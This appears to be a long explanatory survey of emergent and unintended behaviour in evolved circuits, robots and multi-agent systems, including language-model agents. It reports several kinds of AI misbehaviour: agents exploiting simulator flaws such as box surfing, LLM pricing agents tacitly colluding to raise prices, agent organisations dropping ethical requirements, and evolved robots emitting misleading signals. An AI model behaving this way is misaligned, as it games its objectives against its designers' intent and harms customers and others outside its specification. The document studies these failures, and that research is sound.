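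The circuit also came to rely on the temperature at which it had evolved. That was about 31°C, give or take 5 degrees, and the circuit worked perfectly throughout that range. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows, the output flickered for one of the two tones. The circuit had no clock, so it could measure time only by how quickly its components reacted, which changes with temperature.

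Lehman and colleagues also describe the circuit as exploiting the manufacturing quirks of one particular chip. Thompson expected this too, but he tested the circuit in another region of the same chip, where its score fell by about 7%. Another member of the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. A later experiment at Bell Labs, *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999), provides more direct evidence, because the frequencies of its evolved circuits depended on both the temperature and the piece of silicon.

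### Movements that nobody commanded

A robot's body can likewise do things that its controller has no command for. Ecarlat and colleagues used an algorithm that collects many different behaviours to explore how a robot arm could move a small box around a table. In a follow-up experiment, they disabled the gripper so that the controller could no longer open and close it. They expected the arm to push the box about clumsily. Instead, some evolved movements pushed the box towards the base of the arm and then swept the gripper across the table so fast that the collision forced its fingers open around the box. The arm could then carry the box to a wide range of positions.

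In 1996 Moriarty and Miikkulainen saw something similar in a simulated arm that had to reach a point in mid-air. Evolution was taking five times as long as before. When they watched the arm, they found that a change to the simulator had accidentally disabled the main motor, which the arm needed to turn towards distant targets. The arm still reached them by moving its elbow slowly away from the target and then whipping it back, which turned the whole robot a little by inertia. It repeated this until it arrived.

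In both cases, the robot could not drive the joint, but the joint could still move. Disabling the gripper's motor left its hinges in place, and the arm with the dead motor could still rotate if something else turned it. To make a movement impossible, an engineer has to block the movement itself. Inertia and collisions also exist outside the simulator, unlike the free energy of Sims's swimmers, so both tricks might work on hardware. But Lehman and colleagues report no such trial, and a real gripper might be too stiff to force.

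### Spinning towards the light

Watson and colleagues tested their method in a simulator, then ran the evolution itself on physical robots. They built eight robots, each 12 cm across with two wheels and two light sensors, and put them in a pen with a lamp in the middle and an electrified floor that kept them powered. A robot that reached the lamp gained virtual energy and was then sent to a random place at the edge. Robots with more energy broadcast their control settings more often, and robots with less energy were more likely to accept them, so good settings spread without a central computer.

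The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described a well-known solution to this task, in which each sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side. Light on the left speeds up the right wheel, so the robot turns left, towards the light. Watson and colleagues tuned a controller of this sort by hand for comparison. Some of the evolved robots approached the lamp in reverse, and in many runs the robots ended up turning constantly in one direction, tightening or widening the curve according to the light. The evolved robots reached the lamp more often than those with the hand-built controller, even though their movements look wasteful. The evidence for the difference is decent but not conclusive. Over six runs of each, the reported probability that evolution did better was 0.935, just short of the usual standard of 0.95.

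Lehman and colleagues, including Watson, give two reasons for the spinning. First, controllers that spin fill an extremely large part of the search space (the set of all possible controllers), whereas the textbook solution needs a delicate balance and fills a tiny part. Second, spinning was more robust. It still worked at high speed, coped better with differences between robots, and left robots stuck in corners less often. The original paper offers most of this only as hypotheses, so the explanation is less certain than Lehman and colleagues later suggested.

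The controllers were simple enough that we can check part of this by counting them. Each had four weights with 16 possible values, which makes 65,536 controllers. One pair of weights set the wheel speeds when the right sensor was brighter, and the other pair changed them when the left sensor was brighter. If we treat the resulting sums as wheel speeds, about 70% of all controllers turn the robot in the same direction in both cases. Only about 20% turn it in opposite directions, as the textbook solution requires, and the rest go straight or stand still in at least one case. Many controllers in both groups would never find the lamp, so the proportions may be different among successful controllers. But a robot that circles is still the more likely starting point.

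Speed seems to have mattered too. The robots checked their light sensors infrequently, so a fast robot with the hand-built controller could travel too far before detecting that it was off course, and sometimes it missed the lamp. Watson and colleagues had to run this robot below the motors' top speed, while the looping robots could go faster. A designer comparing the two paths on paper would choose the straighter one, because the drawing doesn't show how often the sensors take a reading.

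### Heaps built by robots that avoid obstacles

Sensor placement can produce a new behaviour. In 1996 Maris and te Boekhorst described the Didabots, small wheeled robots that shared an arena with scattered cubes. The robots' controller only made them turn away from obstacles. After a while, most of the cubes were in a few heaps.

This happened because the sensors faced forwards to the left and right, leaving a gap in the middle. A robot that met a cube at an angle detected it and turned away. If the robot met a cube head-on, the cube fitted into the gap and neither sensor detected it, so the robot pushed it along until a second cube came within range of a sensor. The robot then turned away from the second cube and left the first one near it. Two cubes side by side are easier to detect than one, so robots tended to avoid them or add to them, and heaps grew.

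With wider cubes, or a sensor that pointed straight ahead, the robots would have avoided single cubes too, and the same program would have produced plain obstacle avoidance instead of heaps. This illustrates the argument in *New Robotics* (Pfeifer, Iida and Bongard, 2005) that nobody can completely program a behaviour, because it always results from the interaction between a system and its environment.

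The robots also helped each other without any rule for doing so. Pfeifer and Bongard (2006), in *How the Body Shapes the Way We Think*, note that one robot should in theory build the same heaps as a group, but more slowly. In practice, a lone robot often gets stuck and the arena stays cluttered. In a group, another robot eventually bumps into the trapped one and frees it. Pfeifer and Bongard are willing to call this cooperation, provided we remember that this is the observer's interpretation.

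### Accidents that a real trial can miss

Simulator exploits and unexpected uses of real physics look alike to a designer, but they fail differently. A simulator exploit depends on a force or energy that does not exist, so it will fail on any real robot, and one real-world trial will usually expose it. Spinning towards a lamp or using stray electrical coupling works on the real machine, but it may depend on some condition that nobody has recorded. If so, it will pass every trial until that condition changes.

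In 1999, the Zurich researcher Hanspeter Kunz showed a flock of about six robots at a public science fair. The robots followed Reynolds's flocking rules, and each had a 360-degree camera. The images were too coarse for the robots to recognise each other easily, so Kunz put brightly coloured tape on them. They flocked well in the laboratory and at the fair the night before it opened. During the event, some robots kept leaving the flock and driving to the edge of the arena, where many of the children wore the same bright colours as the tape. The earlier onlookers had been academics who, according to Pfeifer and Bongard, dressed in black, grey and beige.

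Kunz had not intended the flocking to depend on what the audience wore. Two successful trials used real robots, and so had the right physics, but they did not reveal this dependence because both had the same sort of audience.

Some people also distrust evolved designs because they look wrong. In *Surprise in Design*, Funes discusses Lego structures he evolved, which had to obey physics but not engineering conventions. Ronald and Sipper had objected that such artefacts lack the familiar look that helps people trust a structure. Funes replies that an aeroplane also looks incapable of flight, and that people accept strange inventions once they prove useful. He has a point, but people trust aeroplanes because they have worked in all kinds of weather, whereas Thompson's circuit worked perfectly only within a range of 10 degrees.

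### Guarding against both

The same problems persist in current robotics, where the usual method is to train a controller in simulation and then transfer it to a real machine. Engineers call the difference between simulation and reality the reality gap. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a survey, warns that controllers can still perform very well in simulation just by exploiting inaccurate models and edge cases in the simulator. *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (2026) mentions navigation programs that learned to take shortcuts through space that a real robot could not cross.

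Small errors matter as well as blatant ones, because they accumulate over a long series of decisions, as *Large Model Empowered Embodied AI* (2025) points out. For example, if a real robot veers one degree per metre more than its simulated twin and nothing corrects it, it will be almost 90 cm off course after 10 metres. Sensors can correct some of this, but each mistake also changes what the robot senses next and may put it in a situation it never met in training, where it is more likely to make another mistake.

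The survey stresses that the reality gap consists of many smaller gaps. *Physical AI* (2026) sorts them by what has gone wrong, and recommends finding out which gap is present before changing anything:

- In a dynamics gap, the simulated body or its surroundings move differently from the real ones. Engineers can send the same series of commands to the simulator and the hardware and compare the responses. They can then measure the real robot and adjust the simulator to match, or add a separate model of how its motors behave.
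- In a distribution gap, the robot meets objects, tasks or starting positions that its training did not cover. The children at the science fair are an example. One remedy is to let the robot run, record the situations it gets into and have an expert label what it should have done there.
- In an objective gap, the simulator counts something as a success that would fail in reality. A robot might push a part to the right depth in a fixture, for instance, although the part would not hold. Here engineers need to check the simulator's successes against physical outcomes and rewrite the test.

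Feldt's aircraft brake would have failed the first of these checks immediately, because no real cable would have reported zero force.

A common defence during training is to vary the simulator at random, for instance by changing the friction or the weight of the parts between trials. A behaviour that works only at one value of friction will then score badly on average. Jakobi developed a related idea for evolved robots in the 1990s. He used random noise to mask the features that a simulator could not model accurately, so that no behaviour could rely on them. Watson and colleagues accept that this provably works, but only if the designer knows in advance which features of the world the robot needs. Knowing this gets harder as robots are given cameras and share their space with other robots.

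Random variation is also limited to what somebody has chosen to vary. Varying the friction, for example, would probably not have stopped Sims's swimmers from twitching, because the Euler method makes the same kind of error at every level of friction.

Engineers also build more accurate simulators, but greater accuracy may not always help. The 2026 navigation paper cites work by Truong and colleagues which suggests that a cruder simulator can produce navigation controllers that do better in the real world. One possible reason is that a detailed simulator has more details for a controller to exploit, and some of them will be wrong. The navigation paper still concludes that new methods need testing on physical robots.

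Physical tests can in turn be varied to catch accidental conditions. Thompson proposed evolving his circuit on about ten chips at once, taken from different batches and kept at different temperatures and supply voltages. A circuit would have to work on all of them to score well, so it could not rely on the quirks of one. He did not promise success, because ten chips cannot cover every combination of conditions, but the chips could run in parallel without slowing evolution down. Doing the same with robots takes much more work. Watson and colleagues found that research robots, including their own, need almost constant attention just to keep working. As a compromise, they suggest evolving controllers in simulation first and then letting a group of physical robots adjust them.

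## Individual goals that combine into unwanted group behaviour

An agent with a sound score, an accurate simulator and a reliable body can still fail when other agents share its space. For example, two warehouse robots may each take the shortest route to a shelf, reach the same door at the same moment and block each other, even though each is doing what its own goal requires.

*Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems* (Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues, 2024) traces such failures to the way a designer divides up a goal. The designer starts with a global specification, F*, a yes-or-no test of whether the whole system does what it should. The designer can rarely work out from F* what each agent should do, because people can simulate many agents acting at once but can't calculate backwards from a good joint result to the right individual actions, and because each agent usually senses only what is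 near it. The designer therefore writes a local specification for each of the N agents, F1 to FN, and trains each agent to meet its own.

Let π1 to πN be the agents' policies, and let π be the joint policy, meaning what they do when they all act together. For a specification F, a property of the system is emergent when

F(π) ≠ F(π1) ∧ F(π2) ∧ … ∧ F(πN)

The sign ∧ means "and", so the right-hand side is true only if every agent passes the test by itself. In practice each agent has its own test, and the harmful case is when every agent passes but the group fails F*. The inequality also covers the opposite case. For example, a lone Didabot often got stuck and failed to gather cubes into heaps, while a group succeeded.

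Two approximations separate F* from what the group does. First, the designer splits the goal, and F1 to FN may not add up to F*. Second, each agent learns its part, and it may meet its local specification only most of the time. Any machine learning system may learn its goal badly, but only a group can have a badly divided goal, which can cause failure even if every agent learns perfectly. Altmann and colleagues set aside an earlier approximation, in which F* may not fully capture what the designer wants.

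### Chasing and blocking

The researchers built two small grid worlds to demonstrate this. In each, two agents move one cell at a time and have to collect targets in as few steps as possible. Each agent's reward is −1 for every step and 50 for every target. Some agents plan a route over the map. Others use reinforcement learning and receive only their own position and that of the nearest target. Neither kind takes the other agent into account. The researchers prepared the agents separately and then put them together, as a factory might combine robots from different suppliers.

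In the first world, coins lie along a quarter circle. One agent starts equally far from the coins at the two ends, so its choice between them is arbitrary. If it picks the end nearer the other agent, the other agent gets there first and moves on to the next coin. The late agent follows it to that coin and is late again. In an example with five coins, which either agent could have collected alone, the leader collected all five in 20 steps. Adding up the rewards gives 230 for the leader and −20 for the follower.

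Altmann and colleagues also tried 20 random layouts with between 2 and 12 coins. Both kinds of agent showed the chasing behaviour in 15 of the layouts. A repair that sent the follower to the other end of the arc saved at least four steps on average.

The second world has two rooms joined by a narrow doorway. Each agent's target is in the other agent's room, and both agents start at the same distance from the door. They reach it together and block each other until the run ends at 30 steps. To break the deadlock, the researchers gave one learning agent an extra target in a corner, which delayed it by two steps. Both agents then finished in 13 steps on average, which suggests that the direct route takes 11. With the original weights, an agent would earn 39 for the direct route, 37 for the detour and −30 for the deadlock.

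For the planning agents, the researchers gave steps in some parts of the map a higher penalty, so that the route with the lowest total penalty curved around the middle of one room. These agents took 16.8 steps on average. However, training converged for only 6 of the 10 random starting points in the doorway task, so the 13-step average presumably leaves out the other four. Those four runs were failures of learning, which a better division of the goal would not have prevented.

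### What the grid worlds can support

Altmann and colleagues designed each repair after seeing the failure. In the coin world, for instance, they changed the planning agents' cost per step from 1 to 0.55 + 0.05y, where y is the grid row. This was just enough to break the tie between two coins, and nobody would choose that formula without knowing about the tie. The experiments therefore show that a designer can remove a known group failure by adjusting the local goals, but they don't show how to predict one. The researchers in effect recommend running the agents together to find such failures, and then revising the specification.

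The fix for the learning agents in the coin world is more general. It treats a coin as further away if the other agent is on the path to it, and it worked across the random layouts. But it relies on giving each agent information it lacked, which is the other agent's position. It can also fail when two paths cross only just before a coin, because the extra distance then takes effect too late.

The account also assumes that the designer knows F* exactly, which Altmann and colleagues acknowledge may not hold in practice. F* is easy to state in a grid game, but a warehouse manager might not realise that the robots must keep the fire exit clear until seeing them queue in front of it.

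The learning agents had never met another agent in training, so their trouble at the doorway may instead come from a distribution gap, like the one engineers find when they move a robot out of its simulator. If so, training the two agents together might solve the problem without changing the rewards. Altmann and colleagues did not report that comparison. The planning agents had no training at all, so their failures fit the original explanation better.

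### Letters that a group agrees on

More recent experiments use language-model agents, in which a program repeatedly prompts a language model to choose an action. The local specification is then mostly a written prompt. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had 24 copies of a model play a naming game. At each turn, two randomly paired agents each chose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. The prompt included the agent's last five interactions but did not mention a wider group, and nothing rewarded group-wide agreement. But with three of the four models, whole groups were using a single letter by about the fifteenth round.

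Agreeing on a letter is harmless, but the groups did not choose the letter at random. When the list contained only Q and M, groups of Llama 3.1 agents favoured M, even though a single agent with an empty memory chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is consistent with having no preference.

The preference appeared at an agent's third interaction. Agents almost always kept a letter that had just matched and switched from one that had not. After two failures, though, agents that had played M and then Q went back to M 85% of the time, while those that had played Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. Averaged over the eight most likely histories, the chance of choosing M was 56%. Each extra choice of M makes the next match on M more likely, so a small imbalance can grow until the whole group uses M.

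The researchers then added agents that always played the other letter, to see how many it took to overturn an established convention. The share needed ranged from 2% of the group (one agent in a group of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and the letter.

Barrie and Törnberg objected that the models may have recognised a well-known game from their training data and reproduced its ending. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues answer that every model they asked took the game to be between two players. The best strategy for two players is to keep the first letter that matches. In a larger group, this strategy would leave different pairs stuck on different letters.

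This reply is not decisive, because a model's answers about a prompt are weak evidence of how it plays. The bias towards particular letters is harder to explain by knowledge of how naming games end, since that knowledge gives no reason to favour M over Q, and different models favoured different letters.

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) repeated the game with eleven pairs of words, some of them socially sensitive. For "her" and "his", individual agents from the four models tested had nearly identical tendencies, but groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents on "his". A single Llama agent leaned towards "straight" over "gay", while groups of six or more leaned towards "gay". Larger groups were also more predictable. In one case, the share of GPT-4o groups that settled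 on the same word rose from 63% to 100% as group size increased.

Testing one agent with an empty memory would have missed all of this, but Flint and colleagues predicted the groups' behaviour by testing single agents with every possible history. With two words and a memory of five interactions, an agent can have 1,365 different histories. The researchers measured how likely the model was to choose each word after each history, then used these probabilities to simulate whole groups. The simulations agreed closely with games between actual models.

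### Majorities that outweigh a preference

Language-model agents may also follow a majority against their own leaning. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, gave 50 copies of a model a choice between two opinions. At each step they picked one agent, showed it what all the others supported, and asked which opinion it supported. The agents had no memory of earlier steps. Let m be 1 when everyone holds the first opinion, −1 when everyone holds the second, and 0 when the group is evenly split. For nearly all combinations of nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the chance that an agent picked the first opinion fitted the curve

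P(m) = ½ (tanh[β(m + h)] + 1)

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority, and h measures its own leaning.

If β is large enough and h small enough, a group can get trapped in the opinion that its members lean against. For example, a hypothetical model with β = 2 and h = 0.2 picks the first opinion 69% of the time when shown an evenly split group, but only 6% of the time when shown a group in which 95% hold the second opinion. A large group of these models that starts with 95% holding the second opinion stays at about 94%. If h is 0.3 instead, the model picks the first opinion 77% of the time when shown an evenly split group, and a group no longer gets trapped. A tester who saw only the 69% and 77% figures would have little reason to expect the groups to behave so differently.

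By this calculation, more than 60% of the opinion pairs could trap groups of Google's Gemma 3 27B, and about 30% could trap groups of ChatGPT. De Marzo and colleagues tested the prediction on 20 random pairs per model, with ten runs per pair, starting each group with 95% of agents on the disfavoured side. The formula correctly distinguished the pairs for which groups stayed on that side from those for which they recovered.

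Whether a group gets stuck on its initial majority opinion depends on the subject. Gemma groups that started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" moved to self-identification, but almost all groups that started with 90% favouring biological sex classification stayed with it. With "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", every group moved to renewable energy. Adding 35 agents with a fixed opinion was enough to change a group's position on the gender question, and the change lasted after those agents left. On energy, even 225 such agents had only a temporary effect.

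De Marzo and colleagues call the trapped groups misaligned, but they measure this against the model's own leaning, which may not be what its designers want. The agents also exchanged only opinions, not arguments. Still, the formula and the naming game both imply that asking one agent for its opinion won't reveal the trap, but showing one agent majorities of different sizes will.

### Requirements that disappear when a task is divided

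In many working systems, a manager agent splits a task among other agents. Altmann and colleagues describe the same step, but here a language model writes the local specifications. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested what is lost when a task is split this way. They used 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicted with ethics to compare a single agent with an organisation of agents that all ran on the same model, Claude Opus 4.1.

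Ten of the tasks were to write a consulting proposal, and were based on cases in which US agencies had taken action against companies. In one, a regional bank wanted higher profits, a goal that a real lender had pursued through discriminatory lending. The other two tasks were to write software. One program had to recommend news articles from a collection in which false stories attracted more views, and the other had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis under a tight budget. The single agent received the whole task. For the proposals, it also received a list of the organisation's roles and an instruction to imagine a discussion among them, so that role-playing alone would not explain any difference.

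The organisations did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics, which the researchers judged mainly by the principles Anthropic publishes for Claude. On the proposals, the ethics gap was 2.92 points on a scale from 1 to 7. Single agents refused more often, and refusals received a perfect ethics score, but the gap was still 2.27 points with refusals excluded. A language model did the scoring, so the researchers also had people rate 74 proposals without knowing which kind of system had written them. On a scale from 0 to 1, these raters gave the organisations 0.38 and the single agents 0.72. The gap varied little across 90 ways of arranging the organisation.

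In the transcripts, Shen and colleagues saw that requirements tended to get lost when the manager left them out of a sub-task. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns about the proposals, but agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, ignored those emails and later stopped writing to the agents that had sent them. In the news task, 30 of 50 single agents combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as filters for sensational headlines, while most organisations used a language model alone. This explanation is based on reading transcripts, so it is less certain than the gap itself.

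The gap also does not appear in every model. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, it nearly vanished for the sepsis task and for the proposals, where it fell from 0.48 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it stayed the same for news recommendations. Shen and colleagues found no comparable gap for two GPT models, although one of them scored poorly on ethics even when working alone.

A single-agent test of Opus 4.1 would have been falsely reassuring, because the model behaved better alone. Testing each member on its own sub-task might not have helped either, because the fault was in what the finished proposal recommended, and there is nothing wrong with a financial projection in itself.

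### Deadlock at the table

Language-model agents can also get stuck, much like the two agents at the doorway. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) uses a problem that the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra formulated in 1965. Five philosophers sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up their left fork at once, nobody can eat. A philosopher alone at the table would always find both forks free, so no test of a single agent could reveal this failure.

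When all the agents acted at the same time, the share of runs with a deadlock ranged from 25% for GPT-5.2 to 90% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agents that moved at random deadlocked in 13% of runs. The researchers then kept Gemini and changed the arrangement around it, with 20 or 30 runs each time:

| Arrangement | Runs with a deadlock |
|---|---|
| Five agents act at once, without messages | 90% |
| One round of messages before each move | 87% |
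| Three rounds of messages before each move | 0% |
| Prompt to think about what the others will do | 5% |
| Odd- and even-numbered agents reach for different forks first | 0% |
| Agents act one at a time | 0% |
| Ten agents instead of five | 10% |

The rule about which fork to reach for works by making the agents differ from one another, as the detour did at the doorway. But computer scientists have known this remedy for decades, so nobody had to devise it in response to the failure.

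Taking turns did not help every model. Claude Opus 4.5 still deadlocked in 60% of runs, largely because its agents kept waiting. Deadlock here includes any step at which all the forks are taken and nobody can eat, even if an agent could put one down at the next step. When all agents acted at once, Claude deadlocked more than twice as often as GPT-5.2, yet the two had almost the same number of meals per step.

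### Groups that nobody designed as a whole

Altmann and colleagues assume that somebody has a goal for the whole group. When shops use AI agents to set prices, each shop has a goal for its own agent, but no one sets a goal for the market. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes experiments by Fish and colleagues in which such agents kept prices above the competitive level although nobody had told them to collude. Small differences in the prompt changed how far prices rose. When the researchers inserted worries about a price war into an agent's reasoning, it set higher prices, which suggests that such worries were part of the cause of the high prices.

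The agents here ended up competing less, though opposed agents can also drive each other into an arms race. The effect depends on the number and type of agents in the market. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that agents that gave weight to future profits raised prices by 22% when there were two of them, 36% when there were three, and only 3% when there were five. Two agents that considered only immediate profit did not raise prices. Pairing a language model with a simpler learning algorithm also kept prices near the competitive level. When prices do rise, each seller may be doing just what its owner asked, and the owner may be pleased with the result, but customers pay more, and no agent's specification includes their interests.

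Li (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, studied agents that traded by email on behalf of different owners. A classifier labelled 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, and such emails appeared in all 20 runs without any attempt to provoke them. More capable models were no better or worse. Misaligned emails are therefore common in such a market, but these figures don't establish whether the trading caused them or whether the same models would write them anyway.

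### Choosing the right test for one agent

A single agent's responses can sometimes predict how a group will behave, but this depends on which responses are measured. Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, measured how far a model moved its opinion, on a scale from 0 to 100, when one other agent stated a different number. DeepSeek was the easiest of five models to influence and Claude the hardest. Yang then had groups of six copies of the same model discuss a question in writing. Contrary to the order found in the one-to-one test, the Claude agents ended up only 3 points apart on average, while the DeepSeek agents stayed far apart.

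A different test of a single agent did much better. Yang showed each model written arguments from a group that disagreed with it and measured how far its position moved. Across 16 models, those that moved further formed groups that ended closer together, with a correlation of −0.70 between the movement and the final spread. The test worked because it resembled the situation the agent would face, so a tester has to know that situation in advance to build it.

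Few researchers make the comparison needed to tell a group effect from a fault in the individual agents. *SoK* (2026), a review of security in groups of language-model agents, counts only six evaluations that compare a group with a run in which everything acts for a single person or organisation. Some failures, such as the philosophers' deadlock, have no single-agent version. For these, the review recommends keeping the group and changing the relation under study, as Hasan and BusiReddyGari did by changing the order in which the agents acted.

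## Competition that produces strategies nobody asked for

An agent that trains alone has little left to learn once it has solved its task. If it trains against an opponent, the task gets harder whenever the opponent improves, even though the reward formula stays the same. Training adjusts the agent's policy to raise its average reward against the opponent's current policy, but the opponent's policy also changes as it trains. The best reply to last week's opponent may lose to this week's, so the agent has to find another. The agent therefore works through a series of problems that nobody wrote, which researchers call an autocurriculum.

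The usual way to train agents through competition is self-play, in which an agent's opponents are copies of itself and so are always about as good as it is. The Go program AlphaGo Zero learned this way. According to its developer David Silver, quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), during 40 days of training the program first discovered the standard corner openings that human players had refined over thousands of years, then dropped some of them for openings of its own, which top players now study. Any winning strategy that self-play finds in Go is legal because the game's rules are complete, but the rules of a simulated physical world usually have gaps, which competing agents can also find.

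### Six stages of hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulator. Each game had one to three hiders and one to three seekers. The world contained up to nine movable boxes, two movable ramps, and randomly placed walls and rooms. An agent could move, grab an object in front of it, and lock an object in place so that only its own team could unlock it.

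A game lasted 240 time steps. During the preparation phase, the first 40% of the game, the seekers could not move and no agent received a reward. After that, the hiders received 1 if all of them were out of the seekers' sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers received the opposite. An agent that strayed too far outside the play area, an 18-metre square, received −10. Agents received no direct reward for using boxes or ramps.

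At first the hiders ran away and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders had learned to build a fort during the preparation phase by pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them. After another 75 million games, the seekers had learned to drag a ramp to the fort and jump in. After only 10 million more, the hiders had learned to counter this by moving the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there before building the fort.

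Baker and colleagues had expected this to be the last stage, since the seekers seemed to have no tools left. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers were bringing a box to one of the locked ramps, climbing the ramp to get on top of the box, and riding the box to the fort. Baker and colleagues call this box surfing. The hiders then learned to lock every box before building their fort. Teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to do this, so the hiders' average reward kept falling even after they had learned the defence.

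Surfing was possible because the simulator let an agent move by applying a force to itself, whether or not it was touching the ground. If the agent stood on a box and grabbed it, the force moved them both. A real robot has to push against the floor to move. If it stood on a box and held on, it would push the box backwards as hard as it pushed itself forwards, so neither would move.

Surfing was therefore a simulator exploit, like the twitching of Sims's swimmers, but here the hiders had to respond to it. They locked every box, which is a sensible precaution only if boxes can carry seekers over the ground. A flaw in the physics thus shaped the behaviour of a team that was not exploiting it.

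The long wait for surfing also shows how hard it can be to tell when such training has finished. About 270 million games passed between ramp defence and surfing, more than twice as many as all the earlier stages combined. A researcher who stopped after 300 million games would have had good reason to think that ramp defence was the final strategy.

In a variant of the game, two seekers collected food pellets scattered around the middle of the arena, and three hiders lost whatever the seekers gained. The hiders used the preparation phase to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes. This protected the food effectively, and no rule forbade touching the seekers. Baker and colleagues had expected the hiders to build a large fort over the food instead.

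### Conditions for the later stages

The sequence of strategies depended on the batch size, which is the amount of experience the training procedure uses for each update of the agents' network. With the standard batch of 64,000 short stretches of play, the agents reached ramp defence in 34 hours and 132 million games, somewhat more than the sum of the rounded figures above. With a batch of 32,000 they needed only slightly more games, but training never converged with batches of 16,000 or 8,000. The same game and reward can therefore produce a series of strategies or nothing of interest, depending on a setting unrelated to the goal.

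Training also used a second network, which estimated future reward from the complete state of the world, including objects the agent could not see. When the researchers restricted this network to what the agent could see, agents trained with the same amount of compute never progressed beyond using ramps.

Variety in the world mattered as well:

| Players | Boxes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages reached |
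|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 a side | 3–9, random shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 a side | 7, fixed shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1–3 a side | 3–9, random shapes | Random | None | 4 |
| 1 a side | 3–9, random shapes | Random | None | 2 |
| 1 a side | 7, fixed shapes | Fixed | None | 2 |

In the fourth of these worlds, the hiders ran away and carried boxes as movable shields instead of building forts. Baker and colleagues attribute the missing stages to reduced randomness. But every world with missing stages also lacked walls, which hiders use as parts of a fort. Having less to build with may also have stopped the agents early.

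To test whether competition was needed, the researchers also trained agents with no opponent and rewarded them for reaching situations they had rarely been in before. These agents moved boxes a lot when the reward counted only the boxes' positions, but much less when it counted everything an agent could observe. The researchers therefore had to choose which features of the world these agents should explore, which they did not have to do for the hiders and seekers.

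### Modest results on other tasks

Baker and colleagues tested whether hide-and-seek agents that had learned to build forts and use ramps had also learned something general about objects. They gave the agents some further training on each of five new tasks in the same kind of world, then compared them with agents that started from scratch and agents that had first trained on the reward for rare situations.

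The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better on three tasks than both the agents trained on rare situations and those that started from scratch. These tasks were locking a box and returning to the starting point, locking four boxes in an order the agents had to discover, and placing boxes on marked sites. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly worse than the agents trained on rare situations at counting boxes that had moved out of sight. On the fifth task, building a shelter around a cylinder, they learned more slowly than the agents that started from scratch and ended up no better.

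The shelter result is the most informative because these agents had already built shelters in millions of games. Agents from the first stage, which had not yet used tools, also did about as well on the two construction tasks as agents from later stages. The researchers suspect that the agents' skills were too closely tied to hide-and-seek to be reused in further training. A strategy that looks like an understanding of construction may be useful only in the game that produced it.

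Agents that already have general knowledge reach the same strategies far sooner. *AgentGarten* (2026) describes hide-and-seek between agents built on pretrained foundation models, which observe the game through generated video. After each round, the agents write down what went wrong in a "playbook" for the next round's agents. They built shelters and used ramps within a handful of games, and learned from four rounds, compared with millions for conventional reinforcement learning. But their pretraining presumably covered ramps and barricades, so their quick success is weaker evidence that competition creates new strategies than the results of Baker and colleagues, whose agents started with no such knowledge.

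### Misleading lights and hidden food

Competition can also affect how agents signal to each other. Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, evolved colonies of ten simulated robots that searched for food in a three-metre-square arena that also contained poison. The food and the poison both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only at very close range, by the colour of the paper underneath. For every 50 milliseconds, a robot gained a point if it was at the food and lost one if it was at the poison.

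Each robot could also switch on a blue light that the others could see. Using the light carried no penalty and no direct reward. But only eight robots could fit around the food at once, so a robot that attracted others to the food might get pushed away.

The controllers were neural networks whose 30 connection weights started at random values. Floreano and colleagues evolved 100 colonies for 500 generations under four arrangements, with 20 runs of each. The robots in a colony were either genetically identical or unrelated, and the algorithm selected either the best individuals or the best colonies. The points system was the same in all four arrangements.

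When the robots were identical and whole colonies were selected, the light became a useful signal. In 12 of the 20 runs, robots lit up near the food and other robots approached. In the other eight, they lit up near the poison, and in seven of these, other robots kept away. The food signal worked better, with an average score of 260 against 197 for the poison signal. Even so, no run switched signals in the last 200 generations, because changing either the signal or the response alone would have broken the signalling system.

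When colonies consisted of unrelated robots and the algorithm selected individuals, the robots tended to light up far from the food in all 20 runs. In 17 of those runs, other robots were still attracted to blue light. These colonies did significantly worse than colonies whose lights the researchers had disabled, so being able to signal hurt their performance. Since the points system was unchanged, the combination of unrelated colony members and individual selection must have caused this.

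Floreano and colleagues suggest why robots would approach a blue light that led them away from food. In their explanation, early robots flashed at random. As robots got better at finding the food, more of them gathered there, so the area around it had the most blue light. Selection then favoured robots that approached blue light, and later those that lit up elsewhere, because this reduced the crowd at the food. The attraction to blue light weakened over the last 200 generations, as this explanation predicts.

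Lehman and colleagues give a more striking version, in which competing robots emitted blue light at the poison to robots that treated blue light as a sign of food. The original paper describes the misleading signal only as light emitted far from the food. It describes a poison signal in detail only for the cooperative colonies, where the signal was an honest warning.

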